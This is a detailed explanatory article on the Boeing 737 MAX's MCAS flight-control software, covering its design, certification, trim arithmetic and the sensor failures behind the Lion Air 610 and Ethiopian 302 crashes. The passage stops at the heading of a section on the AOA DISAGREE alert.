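# MCAS on the Boeing 737 MAX: undisclosed automation that overrode pilots on the evidence of one sensor

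## Pitch control on the 737 and why Boeing added MCAS

On 29 October 2018, Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea 13 minutes after takeoff from Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019, Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed six minutes after takeoff from Addis Ababa, killing all 157 on board. Both aircraft were Boeing 737 MAXs. On each flight, a false reading from one sensor caused flight control software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to push the nose down repeatedly until the crew lost control.

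MCAS could move the aircraft's tailplane with no command from the pilots, most of whom had never heard of it before the first crash. Boeing gave the software that power more because of column forces and certification rules than because of any danger in ordinary flight.

### Angle of attack, stall and trim

The angle of attack is the angle at which a wing meets the oncoming air. It can differ from the angle of the nose above the horizon. For example, an aircraft that is sinking fast can have a level nose and a high angle of attack. As the angle of attack grows, the wing produces more lift, up to a critical value. Past that value, the airflow breaks away from the upper surface, lift drops, and the wing stalls. A pilot recovers by lowering the nose. The 737 has a small pivoting vane on each side of its nose to measure angle of attack. When the measured angle comes close to the stall, a device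 called the stick shaker vibrates the control column.

Pilots control pitch, the up-and-down attitude of the nose, at the tail. Most of the tailplane is a large movable surface called the horizontal stabilizer, and a hinged flap called the elevator runs along its rear edge. When a pilot pulls the column back, the elevator tilts up, the air pushes the tail down, and the nose rises. Holding the column back for long is tiring, so pilots trim the 737, which means tilting the whole stabilizer until the aircraft holds its attitude with no force on the column. Each change of speed, power or flap setting upsets the balance, so pilots trim constantly, usually with thumb switches on the control wheel that run an electric motor.

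If the stabilizer is far enough out of trim, the elevator cannot compensate. The stabilizer is much larger, so moving it one degree shifts the balance more than moving the elevator one degree, and the elevator can travel only so far. When the stabilizer is slightly too far nose-down, the pilot can keep the nose level by pulling back on the column. If the stabilizer moves further, the pilot has to pull harder, and if the nose drops anyway, the plane speeds up, which makes the column heavier. Once the pilot runs out of strength or the elevator runs out of travel, the nose will come up only if the stabilizer moves back. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) listed this among the faults Boeing had to fix before the MAX could fly again. The FAA (2020) wrote that a series of MCAS commands left the stabilizer so far out of trim that the crew could not counter it with the elevator alone.

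### The new engines

The MAX is the fourth generation of a design that the FAA first certified in 1967. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) traces its engine problem to that original design, which sat low because many passengers in the 1960s still boarded by stairs and ground crews lifted luggage into the hold by hand. The engines on the MAX's predecessor, the 737 Next Generation (NG), clear the ground by 17 inches, compared with at least 29 on Boeing's 757. In 2011, facing a more fuel-efficient A320 from Airbus and believing it had no time to design a new aircraft, Boeing decided to put larger, more efficient engines on the NG. The new engines, CFM's LEAP model, would not fit in the old position, so Boeing mounted them further forward and higher.

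Accounts differ on why the new engine placement pitched the nose up. The House committee's staff wrote that engine thrust pushed the nose up further when it was already high. Leeham News' *FAA recertifies Boeing 737 MAX* attributes the effect to the nacelles, the casings around the engines, and this looks like the better explanation. At a high angle of attack, a big nacelle produces lift far ahead of the centre of gravity, which raises the nose. Thrust from engines below the wing also raises the nose, but it did so on the NG too, and moving the engines higher should, if anything, have weakened the effect. Nacelle lift also explains why the nose became too easy to raise in the last few degrees before the stall, with the flaps and landing gear up. Slides published by SINTEF (2020), a Norwegian research institute, also show the nose-up tendency at high angles of attack, at mid-range Mach numbers.

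Leeham News judged that a pilot who knew about the quirk could fly the aircraft perfectly well, but US certification rules also require the force on the column to increase with the angle of attack. The FAA explained this requirement in *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2020), which set the technical conditions for the MAX's return to service. Pilots fly partly by feel. When the column resists more strongly as the wing approaches a stall, a pilot has to pull hard to reach one, but if the resistance slackens, the same pull raises the nose further than the pilot intended.

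Test pilots check for this with a wind-up turn, a banked turn that they tighten steadily so that the angle of attack rises while the speed stays high. In the MAX, they felt the column slacken as they pulled. Boeing's engineers first considered vortex generators, small metal vanes on the wing that help the airflow stay attached, but according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure these did not solve the problem. Boeing then turned to software, adding MCAS to move the stabilizer nose-down when the angle of attack became high with the flaps up and a pilot flying by hand. A pilot who wanted to hold the angle now had to pull harder, as the rules require.

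The Joint Authorities Technical Review (JATR), a panel of specialists from the FAA, NASA and nine other aviation authorities, examined the certification after the crashes. JATR's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) pointed out that MCAS moved the stabilizer to change how the column felt, not to trim the aircraft, and that the regulations weren't written for such a use. The panel believed that if the FAA's engineers had known the details, they would probably have required an issue paper, the formal document in which the regulator and manufacturer settle how to deal with an unusual design. That work would probably have revealed that the stabilizer could overpower the elevator.

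### Was MCAS an anti-stall system?

Within a month of the first crash, journalists were describing MCAS as stall prevention. Fortune (2018) wrote that it lowers the nose "to prevent stalls", and *Boeing jet design flaw led to Lion Air JT610 crash* (The Jakarta Post, 2019) said that it acts when the aircraft is in imminent danger of stalling. Dennis Muilenburg, then Boeing's chief executive, disputed this description, saying that MCAS was meant to give pilots the handling qualities they prefer and was not an anti-stall system.

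Boeing's position has a fair amount of support. The FAA agreed in its directive that MCAS improves handling at angles of attack that a MAX should never reach in normal flight, and that if it stops working the pilot can still lower the nose by pushing the column forward. The agency allows the redesigned MCAS to stop working after a single failure, which it could not do if the aircraft needed MCAS for continued safe flight. While the JATR was at work, Boeing also flew wind-up turns with the system that includes MCAS inoperative, and found nothing unsafe up to about 2g, twice the normal load on the wing.

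The panel's other findings are harder to reconcile with Boeing's denial. Boeing first designed MCAS to fix a problem in high-speed turns. During the flight-test programme it extended MCAS to low speeds and to flight at 1g, the load of ordinary level flight, because, according to JATR, the aircraft's stall characteristics were unacceptable without the extension. In Boeing's stall tests with flaps and gear up, the nose dropped, which is how a pilot is supposed to recognise a stall, but the panel thought MCAS had probably caused the drop. The panel could not rule out that MCAS, together with another function that stiffens the control column near the stall, amounted to stall protection. The answer depended on how the aircraft stalls without help from software, and the panel recommended that the FAA review this.

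Calling MCAS an "anti-stall" system had consequences for certification. FAA guidance does not accept a stall identification system that a single failure can trigger, and JATR's members thought the MAX might have had one. The term poorly describes why Boeing first wanted MCAS, but it is not obviously wrong for the version that airlines flew.

### One certificate, one pilot rating

Besides saving design time, keeping the 737 let Boeing certify parts of the MAX to older standards. A manufacturer that changes an approved aircraft design can often apply to amend its type certificate, which is the regulator's approval of the design, instead of applying for a new one. Under the FAA's Changed Product Rule, the manufacturer then has to reassess the parts it changed and the parts affected by the change, but it can leave the rest on older standards. Boeing applied for the MAX's amendment in June 2012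 and received it on 8 March 2017. The requirements the MAX had to meet dated from 1967 to the time of the application, and in some cases later.

The JATR panel concluded that Boeing and the FAA had followed this rule, but that the rule was too narrow. For example, Boeing carried the angle-of-attack sensors over from the NG unchanged, and nothing new on the MAX affected them. A review limited to changes and the areas they affect would therefore not cover the sensors, even though MCAS depended on them. The panel proposed that regulators also examine "areas affecting a change".

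To fly a large airliner, pilots need a type rating, an entry on the licence that covers one type of aircraft. The MAX shared its rating with the NG, so an airline that already flew NGs could move its pilots to the MAX after a short course on the differences and schedule one pool of crews across both fleets. A separate rating would have meant much more training, and probably two pools. Boeing therefore had a strong commercial reason to keep the list of differences short, and it had promised customers that NG pilots could fly the MAX without simulator training. Listing a new automatic function that moved the tailplane could have made that promise harder to keep.

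### The Speed Trim System

Boeing had a precedent in the Speed Trim System, which was already on the NG and which the MAX kept. The FAA describes it as a system that moves the stabilizer automatically in manual flight when the airspeed departs from the speed for which the pilot trimmed. According to Code7700, a website for professional pilots, it works at low weight, with the centre of gravity far back, high thrust and the autopilot off. In those conditions the aircraft has little natural tendency to return to its trimmed speed, so the system supplies that tendency by trimming nose-down as the aircraft slows and nose-up as it accelerates. The trim wheel beside each pilot's seat turns whenever the stabilizer moves, so NG pilots were used to seeing it turn by itself.

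Boeing built MCAS as an extension of the Speed Trim System. The Technical Advisory Board (2020), a group of experts who had taken no part in the original certification, also classed MCAS as part of that system, so Boeing's description was technically accurate. But the older function responds to airspeed, whereas MCAS responded to angle of attack and existed to make the column heavier. Some aviation experts suspected that Boeing emphasized the connection to avoid the scrutiny that a new function attracts, and the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found internal Boeing records from 2013 that support this suspicion.

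### Concealed, unbounded, single-point

The Speed Trim System had moved the stabilizer without pilot input on 737 NGs for about two decades without an accident like these two, so automatic trim alone cannot explain them. MCAS differed in three properties, any of which a system could have without the others.

An automatic function is *concealed* when the people who must deal with its actions do not know that it exists or what it does. Boeing left MCAS out of the pilots' manuals. Indonesia's National Transportation Safety Committee (KNKT), which investigated the Lion Air crash, concluded that this omission made it difficult for the crew to diagnose what was happening (quoted in The Independent).

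An automated control function is *unbounded* when its design doesn't limit the total it can command, even if it caps each separate command. MCAS moved the stabilizer by a set increment from its current position, according to the FAA, and could then do so again, so a series of modest commands could add up to more than the elevator could counter.

A system is *single-point* when the failure of one component is enough to make the whole system act wrongly. Every MAX had two angle-of-attack vanes, but MCAS used only one on any given flight, so if that vane was wrong, a correct reading from the other made no difference. Cranfield University's *Lion Air Flight 610* quotes KNKT's findings, which named this reliance on one sensor as a contributing factor.

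## The control law: when MCAS acted, how far, and how often

A control law is the rule a flight control computer uses to turn sensor readings into movements of a control surface. KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) lists six inputs for MCAS's control law: whether the aircraft was in the air, the position of the flaps, the angle of attack, the pitch rate (how fast the nose was rotating up or down), the true airspeed, and the Mach number (the aircraft's speed divided by the speed of sound). The output was a command to the electric motor that tilted the stabilizer.

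Pilots read the stabilizer's position on an indicator between their seats, marked in "units" of one degree. At 0 units the stabilizer is against its nose-down stop, at about 4 it is level with the fuselage, and at about 17 it is fully nose-up.

### From a sensor reading to a moving tailplane

*Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process*, a report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), describes the logic that Boeing delivered to airlines in much the same way as KNKT does. As a series of steps, it runs:

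1. Check that the aircraft is in the air, with the flaps fully up and the autopilot off. If not, do nothing.
2. Compare the angle-of-attack reading with a threshold that depends on the Mach number. If the reading is lower, do nothing.
3. If the reading is higher, work out the size of the command from the angle of attack and the Mach number. The largest possible command is 2.5 degrees.
4. Run the trim motor nose-down at 0.27 degrees a second until the stabilizer has moved that far, then stop.
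5. If the reading falls below a reset threshold, move the stabilizer back to where it started and return to step 1.
6. If a pilot presses an electric trim switch at any point, stop and let the pilot's command move the stabilizer. Once the pilot releases the switch, wait five seconds and return to step 1. Any new command starts from wherever the stabilizer now is.

Boeing's *737 max software updates* gives the same conditions and says MCAS was meant for "a very specific set of unusual flight conditions". The full combination is unusual, but airline pilots often fly by hand for a few minutes after takeoff and raise the flaps during that time. With the flaps up and the autopilot off, only the angle-of-attack reading kept MCAS from moving the stabilizer.

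The rate in step 4 comes from KNKT's statement that MCAS would move the stabilizer 0.81 degrees in three seconds. At that rate, a full command takes a little over nine seconds. This is consistent with the flight recorder data, from which the NTSB reports a first activation of 10 seconds on Lion Air 610 and 9 seconds on Ethiopian 302.

The 2.5-degree limit applied at low Mach numbers and shrank to 0.65 degrees at high ones, because a tilted surface produces more force at higher speed. The force grows with dynamic pressure, the pressure that moving air exerts, which grows with the square of speed. At twice the speed, a quarter of the tilt produces about the same force, and 0.65 is about a quarter of 2.5.

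Mach number is an imperfect stand-in for dynamic pressure, though, because it leaves out altitude. Dynamic pressure equals 0.7 × p × M², where p is the pressure of the surrounding air and M is the Mach number. In a standard atmosphere, it is about 18 kilopascals at Mach 0.5 near sea level, but only about 10 at Mach 0.78 at 35,000 feet. Both crashes happened soon after takeoff, at low altitude, where an aircraft can fly fast and still have a fairly low Mach number. MCAS then commands a large stabilizer movement, and each degree of that movement has more effect than it would in cruise.

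### Why a correction re-armed the system

In the tightening turn for which Boeing designed MCAS, step 5 ends each activation. When the pilot eases off, the aircraft's angle of attack falls, which lowers the sensor reading, and MCAS returns the stabilizer to where it began.

A vane stuck at a high reading breaks this loop. The nose drops and the true angle of attack falls, but the reading stays above the threshold, so step 5 never runs. Pulling the column back doesn't stop the motor. On other 737s, a pull interrupts nose-down electric trim, but Boeing disabled this interruption while MCAS was active because a pilot in a tightening turn pulls the whole time and would otherwise have blocked MCAS.

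A pilot could use the trim switch on the control wheel to stop MCAS immediately or move the stabilizer the other way. But using the switch also reset the system. If the angle-of-attack reading was still high five seconds after the pilot released the switch, MCAS issued a new command of up to 2.5 degrees, regardless of how far earlier activations had already moved the stabilizer.

The five-second wait probably came from the older Speed Trim System. Ready For Takeoff Podcast's *B737 Trim System* lists "5 seconds following release of trim switches" among the conditions for Speed Trim to operate, along with a speed between 100 and 300 knots and at least 10 seconds since liftoff. The wait makes sense for Speed Trim because it keeps the automation from working against a pilot who is still trimming, and because Speed Trim acts on airspeed, which changes as the aircraft responds. MCAS had no such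 feedback when its angle-of-attack reading was false, so the same wait became the gap between nose-down commands.

If the reading is stuck high and the pilot never touches the trim switch, MCAS runs once, moves the stabilizer by at most 2.5 degrees, and stops, because nothing resets it. KNKT therefore lists making no more electric trim inputs as one way a crew could have recovered. But a pilot who trimmed only part of the way back got a second activation on top of what remained of the first. Pilots trim when the column gets heavy, and they would have needed to know the reset rule to see any reason not to.

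KNKT also writes that, at the 2.5-degree limit, two cycles "without correction" would have been enough to reach the maximum nose-down position. Taken literally, this can't happen while the sensor reading stays high, because the second cycle starts only after a trim input. It does fairly describe what happens when a pilot trims briefly and then lets go.

According to a JATR observation quoted in Satcom Guru's *flawed assumptions pave path to disaster* (2019), Boeing's engineers concluded that several false activations were no worse than one, because they assumed that the crew would return the aircraft to a trimmed state after each. That conclusion depends on each correction removing all the trim that MCAS had added. Any remainder carries over to the next cycle, which is what made MCAS unbounded.

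### What five cycles add up to

How much carries over depends on how fast the pilots and MCAS can each move the stabilizer. The 737's trim motor has a slower and a faster rate for the pilot's switches, and another two for automatic trim. The table lists these four rates, as given by the Ready For Takeoff Podcast, and adds MCAS.

| Source of the command | Flaps up (degrees a second) | Flaps extended (degrees a second) |
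|---|---|---|
| Pilot's trim switches | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Automatic trim | 0.09 | 0.27 |
| MCAS | 0.27 | does not operate |

The pilot's trim rate with flaps up matters a good deal here, and the podcast is a secondary source for it. The podcast's figure does fit a reading of the Ethiopian 302 flight data in a pilots' forum thread, *Ethiopian airliner down in Africa*, where about 11 seconds of pilot trim moved the stabilizer 1.9 units, or 0.17 units a second. The *737 MAX Flight Crew Operations Manual* (2021), which covers the redesigned MCAS, confirms that MCAS drives the motor at the rate Speed Trim uses with the flaps extended.

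Pilots can normally trim faster than the automation at either flap setting, and about twice as fast with the flaps up. MCAS reversed this, moving the stabilizer about a third faster than a pilot could move it back. It worked only with the flaps up, when the pilot's switches run at their slower rate, but it used the faster automatic rate normally used with the flaps extended.

If MCAS runs for *m* seconds and the pilot then holds the switch for *p* seconds, the stabilizer ends the cycle further nose-down by

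0.27*m* − 0.20*p* degrees.

To cancel the trim MCAS applied, the pilot has to hold the trim switch 1.35 times as long as MCAS ran. A full 2.5-degree activation takes 12.5 seconds of continuous trimming to reverse.

In this example, an aircraft starts in trim at 5 units, and its angle-of-attack reading stays falsely high. The pilot lets MCAS run for seven seconds each time before pressing the trim switch, so each activation moves the stabilizer 1.89 degrees. If the pilot then trims for seven seconds, the stabilizer recovers 1.40 degrees, for a net loss of 0.49 per cycle, while a one-second tap recovers 0.20, for a net loss of 1.69. The table shows the stabilizer's position, in units, over five cycles.

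| Cycle | Seven-second answer: after MCAS | Seven-second answer: after pilot trim | One-second tap: after MCAS | One-second tap: after pilot trim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.11 | 4.51 | 3.11 | 3.31 |
| 2 | 2.62 | 4.02 | 1.42 | 1.62 |
| 3 | 2.13 | 3.53 | 0 (at the stop) | 0.20 |
| 4 | 1.64 | 3.04 | 0 (at the stop) | 0.20 |
| 5 | 1.15 | 2.55 | 0 (at the stop) | 0.20 |

A stabilizer set at 5 units has 5 degrees of nose-down travel left. A pilot who trims nose-up for as long as MCAS trimmed nose-down still loses 2.45 of those degrees over five cycles, or about a minute and a half. That is nearly as much as one full MCAS command left uncorrected. The stabilizer is also much closer to its stop just before the pilot starts to trim than at the end of each cycle. In the fifth cycle, it comes within 1.15 degrees of the stop.

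With one-second taps, the stabilizer reaches the stop during the third activation, 32 seconds after the first one began. If MCAS completes its full 2.5 degrees before each tap, the second activation brings the stabilizer to 0.2 units after about 25 seconds. A crew would probably lose control before that point. Tapping is a natural response for a pilot because corrections in normal flight are small and a short press is usually enough.

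A pilot who fully reverses each activation with the trim switch keeps the trim at 5 units, but the switch cannot stop MCAS from activating again. Reversing a seven-second activation takes about nine and a half seconds, and MCAS starts again five seconds later, so the pilot is holding the switch more than 40 per cent of the time. The timing is close to that on Lion Air 610, where the NTSB counted more than 20 automatic nose-down inputs in six minutes, or about one every 18 seconds.

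The outcome in this example depends on how soon the pilot reacts and how fast the pilot's switches move the stabilizer. If the pilot interrupts MCAS after three seconds, the stabilizer has moved only 0.81 degrees, and about four seconds on the switch will undo that. If the switches had moved the stabilizer as fast as MCAS did, seven seconds of trim would have cancelled seven seconds of MCAS exactly, but the pilot who tapped the switch would still have ended up at the stop.

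MCAS could also move the stabilizer beyond the range of the pilot's trim switches. In another post, Satcom Guru (2019) explains that with the flaps up, the switches work only between about 3.9 and 14.5 units. The travel below 3.9 is for flight with the flaps down, when the wing deflects more air downwards onto the tail. Automatic trim has nearly the full range whatever the flap setting. With the flaps up, a pilot therefore couldn't use the switches to trim down to 2 units, but MCAS could get there in two activations, and in the table it does so even against the one-second taps.

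### From 0.6 degrees to 2.5

The first version of MCAS was much weaker and could move the stabilizer by 0.6 degrees, about a seventh of the 4.2 degrees between the level position and the nose-down stop. According to published accounts of the design, it required both a high angle of attack and a high load factor (the wing's lift divided by the aircraft's weight, measured in g). These accounts are consistent with JATR's finding that Boeing extended MCAS to 1g flight only later.

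Boeing made the revision in March 2016. According to KNKT, its purpose was to improve stall behaviour at low Mach numbers with the wings level. The new limit at low Mach was 2.5 degrees, more than four times the old one. At high Mach the limit was 0.65 degrees, so the system had barely changed there. KNKT doesn't treat the revision as irregular in itself. Stall behaviour is hard to predict by analysis, and manufacturers often adjust control software after test flights.

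A stall test with the wings level takes place at about 1g. If MCAS had still needed a high load factor, it wouldn't have operated in the tests for which Boeing was changing it, so Boeing had to remove that requirement. Load factor is not among the six inputs that KNKT lists for the delivered version.

Leeham News' *Fly by steel or electrical wire, Part 13* attributes the fast trim rate to the same extension. Above an angle of attack of about 10 degrees at low speed, the normal automatic rate was too slow to counter the pitch-up in time, so Boeing used the faster one. Leeham News notes that if a false signal triggers the system, the faster rate moves the stabilizer further before the pilot reacts, but that the stabilizer is less effective at low speed, so the trouble takes some time to build up. This helps only while the aircraft stays slow, and the aircraft gains speed if its nose keeps dropping.

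It is less clear whether the faster rate came with the 2016 revision. According to KNKT, Boeing justified its existing high-Mach simulator tests partly by saying that the stabilizer still moved the same amount in three seconds. This suggests that the rate had not changed, at least at high speed.

The loss of the load-factor condition did as much to make the crashes possible as the increase in the limit from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees. In a level turn, the load factor is 1 divided by the cosine of the bank angle. At 30 degrees of bank, about as steep as airline pilots normally turn, it is 1.15, and it reaches 2 only at 60 degrees. A version of MCAS that required a load factor well above 1 would have done nothing in an ordinary climb, however wrong the angle-of-attack reading and however high the limit. It could have activated wrongly only if the acceleration measurement was also faulty or the aircraft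 turned hard while the vane was already wrong. Boeing had designed the function for a manoeuvre that passengers should never experience, but without the load-factor condition, a false angle-of-attack reading was enough to trigger it on any departure as soon as the crew raised the flaps with the autopilot off.

Suppose instead that Boeing had dropped the load-factor condition but kept the limit at 0.6 degrees. A false reading would still have set MCAS off after takeoff, but three seconds on the trim switch would have undone each activation. A pilot who only tapped the switch would have lost just 0.4 degrees a cycle. Starting from 5 units, the stabilizer would then have reached its stop on the twelfth activation, about a minute and a half after the first, compared with about half a minute in the delivered version. The crew would have had more time and a far easier correction to make, but there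 would still have been no limit on the total trim MCAS could command. In its later review of the aircraft, the FAA listed MCAS's repeated commands after a reset and the extent of its trim authority as separate safety issues.

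## One vane: how a false reading reached the stabilizer

On any given flight, MCAS used the angle-of-attack reading from a single vane. Ethiopia's Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau (EAIB) describes the equipment between that vane and the stabilizer in its final report on the second crash, *Investigation Report on Accident to the B737-MAX8 Reg. ET-AVJ* (2022).

### From the vane to the trim motor

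Each angle-of-attack sensor has a small wedge-shaped vane on the outside that swings to line up with the passing air. The vane turns a shaft balanced by a counterweight inside the sensor. Two resolvers independently convert the shaft's angle into electrical signals. A heater inside the vane keeps ice off.

One resolver feeds the stall management computer on its side of the aircraft, which decides when to run the stick shaker. The other feeds the air data inertial reference unit (ADIRU) on that side, which works out airspeed, altitude and Mach number. MCAS used the ADIRU's signal, which reached the stabilizer in four steps:

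1. The vane turns the shaft, and the resolver sends a signal to the ADIRU.
2. The ADIRU converts the signal into an angle of attack and passes it, with the Mach number, to the flight control computer on the same side.
3. If that computer is in command, MCAS compares the angle with its threshold and works out a nose-down command.
4. The command runs the trim motor, which turns a jackscrew (a large threaded rod) that tilts the stabilizer.

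The left flight control computer got its angle-of-attack readings only from the left vane, and the right computer only from the right vane. Only one computer could command the trim motor at a time. The left computer took command when the crew powered up the aircraft, and command then alternated from flight to flight. Certain failures could also switch it in the air.

A broken left vane could therefore set off MCAS only when the left computer was in command. With the right computer in command, the stick shaker would still have gone off and the captain's airspeed would still have been wrong, but MCAS would have used the good vane and would not have activated. In both crashes, the left vane was faulty and the left computer was in command.

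Because MCAS read only one vane on each flight, the second vane did not make a false activation less likely. Suppose each vane has a probability *p* of reading falsely high on a given flight. The probability of a false reading reaching MCAS is then *p*, whichever vane it reads. If MCAS had acted only when both vanes read high, a false activation would have required both to fail on the same flight, which has a probability of about *p*² if the failures are independent. If *p* is one in 100,000, *p*² is one in ten billion. Real failures are not fully independent, since a flock of birds can hit both sides of the nose and a repair shop can make the same mistake twice, so the reduction in risk would have been smaller but still large.

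### What the ADIRU checked

The ADIRU checked the sensor, but most of its checks were electrical. According to EAIB, the ADIRU declared the signal failed if the resolver's output was zero volts, if the signal's combined amplitude or the sensor's supply voltage was out of range, or if the calculated shaft angle lay beyond the sensor's mechanical stops. When it did so, the systems receiving the data stopped using them, and the pilot's display showed a warning flag in place of the speed and altitude scales.

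These checks could detect a broken circuit, but not a bent, missing or wrongly calibrated vane on a working circuit, because they accepted any angle the shaft could physically reach. MCAS added no checks of its own, such as comparing the reading with the other vane's or testing whether the angle was plausible given how the aircraft was moving.

The aircraft had the data for such a plausibility check. In steady flight with the wings level and no vertical wind, the angle of attack is roughly the pitch angle minus the climb angle. For Ethiopian 302 at 05:40:38 UTC, EAIB gives a pitch angle of about 2.5 degrees, a climb of 350 feet a minute and a correct airspeed reading of 332 knots on the first officer's side. These figures give a climb angle of about half a degree and an angle of attack of about 2 degrees. The left vane was reading roughly 50 degrees or more above the right one. Gusts and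 turns can throw the estimate off by several degrees, so it would be a poor substitute for a vane, but it was accurate enough to reject the left vane's reading.

### The sensor on Lion Air 610

Boeing delivered the Lion Air aircraft in August 2018, and intermittent faults began in early October. Flight recorder data in KNKT's report show speed and altitude flags from a flight out of Tianjin onwards. On 28 October, the day before the crash, engineers in Denpasar, Bali, replaced the left angle-of-attack sensor with a second-hand one repaired by Xtra Aerospace in Florida.

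The replacement sensor read about 21 degrees too high. Neither Xtra Aerospace nor the engineers in Denpasar caught the error. The engineers were supposed to test the sensor after fitting it, but nobody recorded the readings. Investigators received photographs as proof of the test, but found that they showed a different aircraft.

Bellamy (2019), reporting on the Indonesian findings, lists the misaligned sensor among the causes of the crash, along with failures in pilot training and certification oversight. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure counted at least three missed opportunities to catch the faulty sensor.

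If the old sensor caused the flags, as the engineers evidently thought, replacing it made things worse. The ADIRU could detect the old fault, and when it appeared, the data became invalid and the systems downstream stopped using them. The replacement sensor sent a healthy electrical signal with the wrong angle in it, so the data stayed valid and MCAS used them.

A simple limit on believable angles might not have caught this error. At a true angle of attack of 5 degrees, the sensor would have read 26 degrees, which is very high but possible in a stall. Comparing the two vanes would have exposed the fault at once, because the constant bias in one would have kept their readings 21 degrees apart.

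### The vane on Ethiopian 302

The Ethiopian aircraft's left vane worked normally through the takeoff roll and liftoff. At 05:38:44, with the aircraft just above 50 feet, its reading dipped to 11.1 degrees and then rose to 35.7, while the right vane read 14.9. Three-quarters of a second later, the left reading had reached 74.5 degrees. The right vane's reading peaked at 15.3. If the left reading had been correct, it would mean that the air was meeting the aircraft from almost directly below.

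Investigators disagree about what happened to the vane. The NTSB (2023) concluded that it broke off when it hit a foreign object, most likely a bird. The EAIB blamed electrical faults present since the aircraft left the factory, which it said made the sensor's heater fail and led to the false readings.

Lincoln Daily News' *U.S. safety experts dispute aspects of Ethiopia 737-MAX air crash findings* reports that nobody recovered the sensor from the crash site, so examining it can't settle the question. The Ethiopian investigators argued that a search of the runway area had found neither pieces of the vane nor a dead bird. According to Fear of Landing's *The faulty AOA sensor on Ethiopian flight 302*, the Americans replied that the search took place eight days after the crash and left out the area around taxiway D, which the aircraft was passing over when the reading jumped. The search results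 are therefore weak evidence either way.

EAIB also cites the aircraft's maintenance history as evidence. Eighteen days after delivery, pilots began reporting brief swings in the displayed altitude and vertical speed, and one crew reported an uncommanded roll with the autopilot engaged. Three days before the crash, the auxiliary power unit, a small engine in the tail that supplies electricity on the ground, shut itself down. A power outlet beside the captain's seat had also failed. The bureau points out that a bird strike cannot explain any of these faults.

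That is true, but nobody claims a bird caused those faults. The bureau needs a link between them and the left vane, and the maintenance entries don't supply one. In the first altitude report, the fault appeared on both pilots' displays for about two seconds, which is hard to attribute to a sensor that feeds only one side. The power outlet and the auxiliary power unit are separate equipment.

The flight data fit a broken vane better than an electrical fault. The stick shaker went off, so the stall management computer, which gets its signal from a different resolver, must also have received a high angle. Two resolvers would be unlikely to fail in the same direction at the same moment, but both would read high if the shaft they measure had turned. If the vane broke off, the counterweight still on the shaft would probably turn it. The ADIRU also never flagged the signal as failed, which it should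 have done if the sensor had lost its supply voltage.

The heater did stop working at about the same time. Its warning light, which is designed to come on three to five seconds after the current drops, came on at 05:38:48, so the current was lost between 05:38:43 and 05:38:45. Both explanations predict a heater failure. If the vane snapped off, its heater went with it. But losing the heater does not explain why the vane would turn, because a heater only prevents ice, and the airport was at about 16 degrees Celsius that morning with few clouds.

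BEA (2023), the French accident investigation agency that read out the flight recorders for Ethiopia, refers to the "rupture" of the vane. AviationPros' *Final Report on Boeing 737 Max Crash Sparks Dispute Over Pilot Error* reports that the American and French agencies both rejected the Ethiopian claim of "production quality defects". An impact looks much more likely than an electrical fault, but without the sensor, the evidence for a bird strike is circumstantial. The disagreement does not extend to MCAS, and the NTSB accepts that it played a role in the crash.

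### How the false reading produced other alarms

The stick shaker and MCAS responded to the same vane. EAIB writes that the speed trim system enables MCAS above the angle of attack at which the stick shaker operates. A false reading high enough to trigger MCAS would therefore normally have started the column shaking already. The left stall management computer drives only the captain's shaker, but both pilots can feel it because their columns are mechanically linked.

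The false angle also corrupted the captain's airspeed and altitude readings. An aircraft measures outside air pressure through static ports, small openings in the fuselage. Air flowing past the fuselage disturbs the pressure there by an amount that depends partly on the angle of attack, so the ADIRU uses the vane's reading to correct for it. If that reading is false, the correction is wrong, and so are the airspeed, altitude and Mach number calculated from the corrected pressure.

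On Ethiopian 302, the captain's airspeed display read 246 knots when the first officer's read 267. The captain's displayed altitude was about 400 feet too low at first and later more than 1,000 feet too low. These errors were far above the thresholds for two of the MAX's display alerts. IAS DISAGREE is meant to appear when the two indicated airspeeds differ by more than 5 knots for five seconds, and ALT DISAGREE when the two altitudes differ by more than 200 feet for five seconds.

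The Mach error probably also made MCAS move the stabilizer slightly more. The left computer took its Mach number from the left ADIRU, whose airspeed was reading low, and MCAS commands more stabilizer movement at lower Mach numbers.

The table follows the effects of the left vane's failure during the first 76 seconds, using the times and causes in EAIB's report.

| Time (UTC) | Effect in the cockpit | Connection to the left vane |
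|---|---|---|
| 05:38:44 | Stick shaker starts | Stall management computer receives a very high angle |
| From 05:38:44 | Captain's airspeed and altitude fall below the first officer's | ADIRU applies the wrong pressure correction |
| 05:38:48 | Master caution and anti-ice lights come on | Vane heater loses current |
| 05:38:51 | Flight director pitch bars disappear on both displays for some seconds | Left and right pitch guidance differ too much |
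| 05:38:51 | Captain's airspeed appears inside the red-and-black warning band | Computed minimum speed is higher than the displayed speed |
| 05:39:29 | Aircraft rolls gently from side to side | High angle most likely weakens the yaw damper, which steadies the aircraft |
| 05:39:23 to 05:39:56 | Autopilot lowers the nose, then disconnects | Autopilot tries to accelerate to the false minimum speed |
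| 05:40:00 | Stabilizer starts moving nose-down | Flaps reach the up position, and MCAS activates |

The alarms also contradicted one another. The left stall management computer eventually calculated a minimum safe speed above 340 knots, the aircraft's maximum operating speed, and no check rejected the result. At 05:41:21 the overspeed warning began to sound, correctly, because the aircraft was above 340 knots. The stick shaker was still warning of a stall, and the warning band still filled the captain's speed scale. A ground proximity warning had already sounded, also correctly, because the aircraft was sinking.

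No alarm identified MCAS. According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, Boeing had rejected an indicator light for it. Pilots could see the trim wheel turning, but they were used to seeing the Speed Trim System turn it. They could also feel the column getting heavier, but a separate system, the elevator feel shift, can cause that too. It roughly doubles the column force in a stall, and a false angle-of-attack reading can activate it.

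One message on Ethiopian 302 did identify the faulty part. The heater failure lit "L ALPHA VANE" on the overhead panel, and "alpha vane" is a common name for the angle-of-attack vane. The captain read the message aloud about four minutes after it would have come on. But it indicates only a loss of heating, not that the vane's reading is wrong or that the reading can move the stabilizer.

### The AOA DISAGREE alert

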